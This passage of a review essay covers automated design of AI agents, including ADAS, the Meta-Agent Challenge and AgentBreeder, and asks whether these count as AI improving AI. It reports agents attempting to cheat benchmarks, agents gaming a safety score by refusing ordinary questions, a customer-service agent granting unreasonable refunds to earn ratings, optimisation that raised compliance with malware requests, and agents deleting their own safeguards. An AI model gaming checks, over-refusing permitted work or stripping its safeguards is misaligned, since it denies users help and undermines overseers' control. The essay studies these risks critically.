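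That was the usual outcome, because the designed agents cost more to run. They broke even only on DROP and MMLU, at about 15,000 questions, and only when the meta agent had ignored its earlier designs. When it used the full archive, as in the original method, they never broke even on any of the four benchmarks. Cost per correct answer is a harsh standard, however, because a user who needs the highest accuracy may willingly pay twice as much for a few more points.

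### The Meta-Agent Challenge

By 2026, coding agents could run a whole development project by themselves, without a fixed search algorithm directing them. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they could build other agents this way. Each coding agent got a sandbox, practice tasks and a service that scored its attempts. It had 12 hours to build an agent for competition maths, graduate-level science or competitive programming, and 24 hours to build one for SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. The researchers then scored the finished agents on hidden tasks. The finished agents ran on smaller models, Qwen3-8B in the first three domains and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two.

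Only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and domain beat the "human baseline" on average over three runs. That baseline varies by domain. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, it is the better of two established hand-built agents, Terminus-2 and OpenHands. For maths, science and programming, the only baseline Lu and colleagues describe is the "Naive Agent", a minimal program with standard prompts and no optimisation. In those three domains, then, 18 of 21 combinations did worse than ordinary prompting.

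Three of the five wins were also against this minimal agent, and two of those were by less than one question. The only clear win of the three was Claude Sonnet 4.6's, with 78.3% in maths against 73.3%. The other two wins were on Terminal-Bench, where agents built by Claude Opus 4.7 solved an average of 39.3% of tasks and those built by DeepSeek-v4-Pro 34.5%, compared with 32.6% for Terminus-2.

Results varied widely between runs. The maths agents built by Kimi K2.5 scored 31.7%, 70.0% and 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built two science agents that scored above 56% and a third that scored zero. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points, while no baseline's exceeded 5.3. Some of the worst failures had mundane causes, such as an agent running out of time before saving any answers. The auditing system flagged five runs for attempted cheating, but none gained from it.

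The best designs were simple. In the reasoning domains, they sampled several answers in parallel and took a majority vote, with some variation in the prompts and some use of code. None used the tree searches or teams of planners and workers that are common in the research literature. The best SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench agents were plain loops with a few tools and one reminder to check the work before finishing. The core of the best reasoning design was already present in self-consistency, a method from 2022.

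Starting conditions probably matter a great deal too. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 built agents for Claude Haiku 4.5 that averaged only 26.2% on Terminal-Bench. In Meta-Harness, the same model had built the scaffold that scored 37.6% with Haiku 4.5 on the same benchmark, but it started from two strong hand-built agents and could tune its design on the tasks used for scoring.

The count of 5 in 39 comes from models available in early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, have results only for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 did badly on both, but Opus 4.7 averaged 60.9% on SWE-bench, compared with 44.3% for Opus 4.6. If one model update can add that much, the count probably understates what coding agents could do by the end of 2026.

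## Safety claims and the case as evidence of AI improving AI, 2024 to 2026

The safety statement in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* addresses the danger posed by the code that GPT-4o writes during a search. It also addresses the danger that automating agent design could speed up AI progress as a whole.

Hu, Lu and Clune thought it "highly unlikely" that the models they used would write overtly malicious code, but warned that generated code could still do damage because of a model's limited ability or poor alignment. They therefore ran all of it in containers, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. They also inspected the code by hand for harmful behaviour and put warnings in their repository.

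"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" acknowledges the danger that ADAS could bring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, sooner than manual design would. The paper leaves aside the debate over advancing AI capabilities, but argues that publishing the work was net beneficial because anyone who can pay to query a model over the internet can write a powerful ADAS algorithm without expensive hardware, and other researchers ought to know this. It also argues that ADAS can make agents safer, because it produces explicit workflows that people can read and audit. It describes further development of self-improving AI as apparently inevitable and calls for research on "safe-ADAS", which might draw on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks outputs against written principles.

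The first version, from August 2024, already had the argument about easy access and the call for safe-ADAS, but it recommended sandboxes only as an ideal. The account of the authors' own containers and inspections came later, as did the argument about auditing. The first version also specified that a safe algorithm would run no harmful code during the search and would refuse to create dishonest, unhelpful or harmful agents, a useful detail that was later dropped.

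The precautions suited the experiments because the agents answered exam-style questions, and the five main searches produced only about 145 agents, few enough for a person to check each one. But a container only protects the researcher's computer while the search runs. It doesn't protect someone who later uses a discovered agent for real work outside the container.

### Does an easy method argue for publishing?

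If a few hundred dollars and a short Python program are enough to automate agent design, keeping the method secret would have protected very little. AFlow appeared two months after ADAS, and several earlier systems had come close to the same method. The finding was also useful to people who think about controlling AI, because limits on who can buy powerful chips would not stop someone who rents a model by the query. The company that runs the model could at least notice the traffic.

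The ease of the method is also a reason for caution, because nobody can withdraw an easy method once it is public. The argument only supports announcing that ADAS works. Hu, Lu and Clune also released their code and prompts, which made the method easier still, and they give no separate reason for that in their final statement. The appeal to inevitability adds little support, because even if self-improving AI is bound to come, publication can affect how soon it comes and who has it first.

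This release probably did little harm, since its agents answered exam questions and its main ideas were already known. That defence depends on the system being modest, so it would not justify releasing an equally easy method for building agents that could do serious damage.

### Readable code and unpredictable behaviour

The auditing argument is partly right, because the code shows which calls an agent makes and in what order. But the agent's behaviour also depends on what the model returns from each call, which the code doesn't show. People can also misread the code. "Automated Design of Agentic Systems" credits its best ARC agent's success to the agent's feedback mechanism, although the printed code scrambles the feedback.

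Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported a more worrying example in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They used AFlow to improve an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The search started from a single model call that wrote an answer and ran for 20 iterations, with coding performance as its only goal. They then gave the original and optimised agents requests for harmful programs from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. After optimisation, the share of requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

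The optimised workflow made three independent attempts at a program and then used an "ensemble" step to choose among them. Nothing in this workflow looked dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the ensemble step favoured more detailed solutions. In one case it chose working malware that communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation that only printed text.

Extra attempts alone could produce much of this effect. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will refuse three times in a row in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases, which is close to the measured 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are not independent, especially at the low temperature used here, so the choice of detailed answers probably mattered too. A person who built the same ensemble by hand might well have made the agent just as unsafe. Shao and colleagues did not test a hand-built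 ensemble, and they report only one optimised workflow on one model. The result is good evidence that a search for better performance can make an agent less safe without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that automated design is less safe than human design.

Adding a safety instruction to the ensemble step helped only a little. Refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, still far below the starting level.

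The same study also points to a risk in another idea from the ADAS paper, Hu, Lu and Clune's suggestion that deployed agents could keep improving from user feedback. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases and ratings in memory. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, although the model's weights had not changed.

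Ordinary programming experience had a similar effect. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests. After three rounds of saving lessons from SWE-bench tasks to memory, it refused 54.4%. Instructing it to treat the memories as reference material raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

### Putting safety into the score

The obvious remedy is to score agents on safety as well as performance during the search, as *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) does. Its search starts from the same seven hand-built agents as the ADAS experiments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes new ones by changing one agent or combining two. Each run lasts 20 generations of ten new agents.

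To measure safety, Rosser and Foerster gave each agent 100 prompts from SaladData, a benchmark of harmful requests strengthened with techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A judge model marked the answers against yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The algorithm then grouped agents with similar code. Within each group it kept the Pareto front, the agents that no other agent in the group could beat on one score without doing worse on the other. It chose the next generation's parents from these fronts.

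The table shows the agent from each run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness scores, after Rosser and Foerster excluded agents that gamed the safety test. The best hand-built agent scored 40.8 on safety. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best hand-built agent scored 87.2 on it.

| Search | Capability: best hand-built agent | Capability: chosen agent | Safety: chosen agent | Helpfulness: chosen agent |
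|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4%, the mean of relative gains of about 111%, 107% and 21% over the best hand-built agent. They also state that capability stayed the same or rose, by as much as 21% on GPQA. The GPQA gain came from a different agent than the safety gain, and that agent scored only 57.6 on helpfulness. On DROP, the chosen agent was 16 points less capable than the best hand-built one. Only the MMLU search combined a large safety gain with no loss of capability, and its agent lost 11 points of helpfulness.

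The search can find much safer agents, but they usually perform worse in other ways. Some agents also exploited the safety score. One from the GPQA run scored 95.2 on safety and only 49.6 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster explain that some agents had learned to refuse any question outside their domain, which is safe but unhelpful. The helpfulness test revealed this problem, but the search did not include that test.

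The hand-built agents differed a lot in safety too, from 18.0 for Role Assignment to 40.8 for Step-back Abstraction, which asks the model to consider general principles first. People who choose a scaffold for its accuracy therefore also choose a level of safety, even if they don't measure it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites the 79.4% figure to argue that researchers should treat scaffold design as a safety variable in its own right.

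Rosser and Foerster also replaced the safety score with one minus that score, so that the algorithm rewarded harmful answers while still rewarding capability. It found agents that were easier to attack. This complicates the hope that publishing ADAS would lead to safer versions, because anyone with a safe-ADAS algorithm can make it unsafe by changing the scoring formula.

Later work considers stronger attackers and agents that edit themselves. *MaMa* (2026) designs teams of agents to stay safe when an attacker overwrites some members' instructions and makes those members work together. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that can edit its own scaffold may delete the safety restrictions in it. The paper recommends keeping safeguards where the agent cannot edit them and having people review the evolved code before use. The first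 recommendation looks more reliable, because reviewers could miss a problem in code that seems as harmless as the AFlow workflow did.

### Did an AI improve AI?

*Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) lists 39 cases collected for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The list was last updated in October 2023, before the ADAS paper, but it includes PromptBreeder and Self-Refine. Self-Refine is one of the hand-built baselines in the ADAS experiments, so by Woodside's broad standard, some of the designs that Meta Agent Search had to beat were already cases of AI improving AI.

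Later researchers have mostly cited the ADAS paper for its method. Rosser and Foerster call it "seminal" and discuss it under the heading of "self-referential self-improving systems". Shao and colleagues cite it as an example of treating workflow design as a search through code, and count it among studies of agents that optimise their own way of working. Both classifications are a little generous, since the 2024 meta agent never changed its own code or instructions.

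There is still a good case for calling the result AI improving AI. People use models inside scaffolds, and in 2024 designing better scaffolds was a job for researchers, who published papers about it. GPT-4o did much of that job without being told which agent to build. On DROP, its best agents clearly beat all seven hand-built designs, whether or not it had those designs to copy.

A sceptic can describe the same experiment as one fixed model arranging calls to a weaker fixed model, with neither learning anything that lasted beyond the run. GPT-4o answered the questions better than any agent it built, so a user could have switched models instead. People wrote the framework and chose the tasks and the score. Most importantly, the agents it built could not help with the next round of design, because a GPT-3.5 agent that is good at school maths is no better at writing agents.

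Both descriptions are accurate. An AI produced better AI systems than those its creators chose for comparison, at least on reading comprehension. But recursive self-improvement requires the improved system to do the improving, so that each gain helps produce the next. In Meta Agent Search, only the archive carried over from one design to the next, and El and colleagues later got better agents when they hid the meta agent's earlier designs from it. The sceptic is right about recursion, which matters most for claims about runaway progress.

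### Another agent's scaffold, one's own, or the model itself

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* makes the difference clearer by writing an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold.

In the 2024 experiments, a designer with fixed weights (θ) and a fixed scaffold (Σ) wrote new scaffolds for a different model, whose weights were also fixed. Under "Higher-order ADAS" in their list of future work, Hu, Lu and Clune point out that the designer, which they call the meta agent, is itself an agent, so a search could improve it too, and could then improve whatever had improved it. They did not try this in the paper.

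An agent that rewrites its own scaffold uses the current Σ to produce the next one, while θ stays the same. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) is an early example. It gives an improvement program its own code and a way to score results, has a language model write several candidate improvements, and keeps the one with the highest score. The Darwin Gödel Machine is another example. Gains can in principle build on one another, but the unchanged model may limit them. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports improvement on some tasks and concludes that "there seem to be limits" to what scaffold changes alone can achieve.

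Improving model training changes the model's weights, θ, or the process that produces them. *SIA* (2026) combines this with scaffold changes in one system. Better weights can help with every task the model does, including writing the next scaffold or training program. The ADAS results suggest that improving training is the more powerful route, since changing the model raised ARC scores more than changing the scaffold did.

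The auditing argument fails when a system also updates its weights, because people cannot read new weights line by line as they can a new scaffold. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* relies on human oversight of every step as a main safeguard, but concedes that such oversight is "clearly inadequate" on its own for these systems. Its other proposal, to run safety tests on each new version before it may produce the next, still applies to them.

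### Inside the laboratories in 2026

By 2026 the best evidence of AI helping to improve model training came from AI companies. Clune has his own company, Recursive, and *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Progress at these laboratories comes from much stronger general coding models, and there is no good reason to credit Meta Agent Search.

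Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. It also describes a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model, in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

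This is far closer to improving the process that makes AI than anything in the 2024 paper. But people still set the goal and the score, as they did for Meta Agent Search. Anthropic says of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". It reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

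OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes similarly uneven progress. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running trained models.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders' evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that early transparency laws do not focus on such automation.
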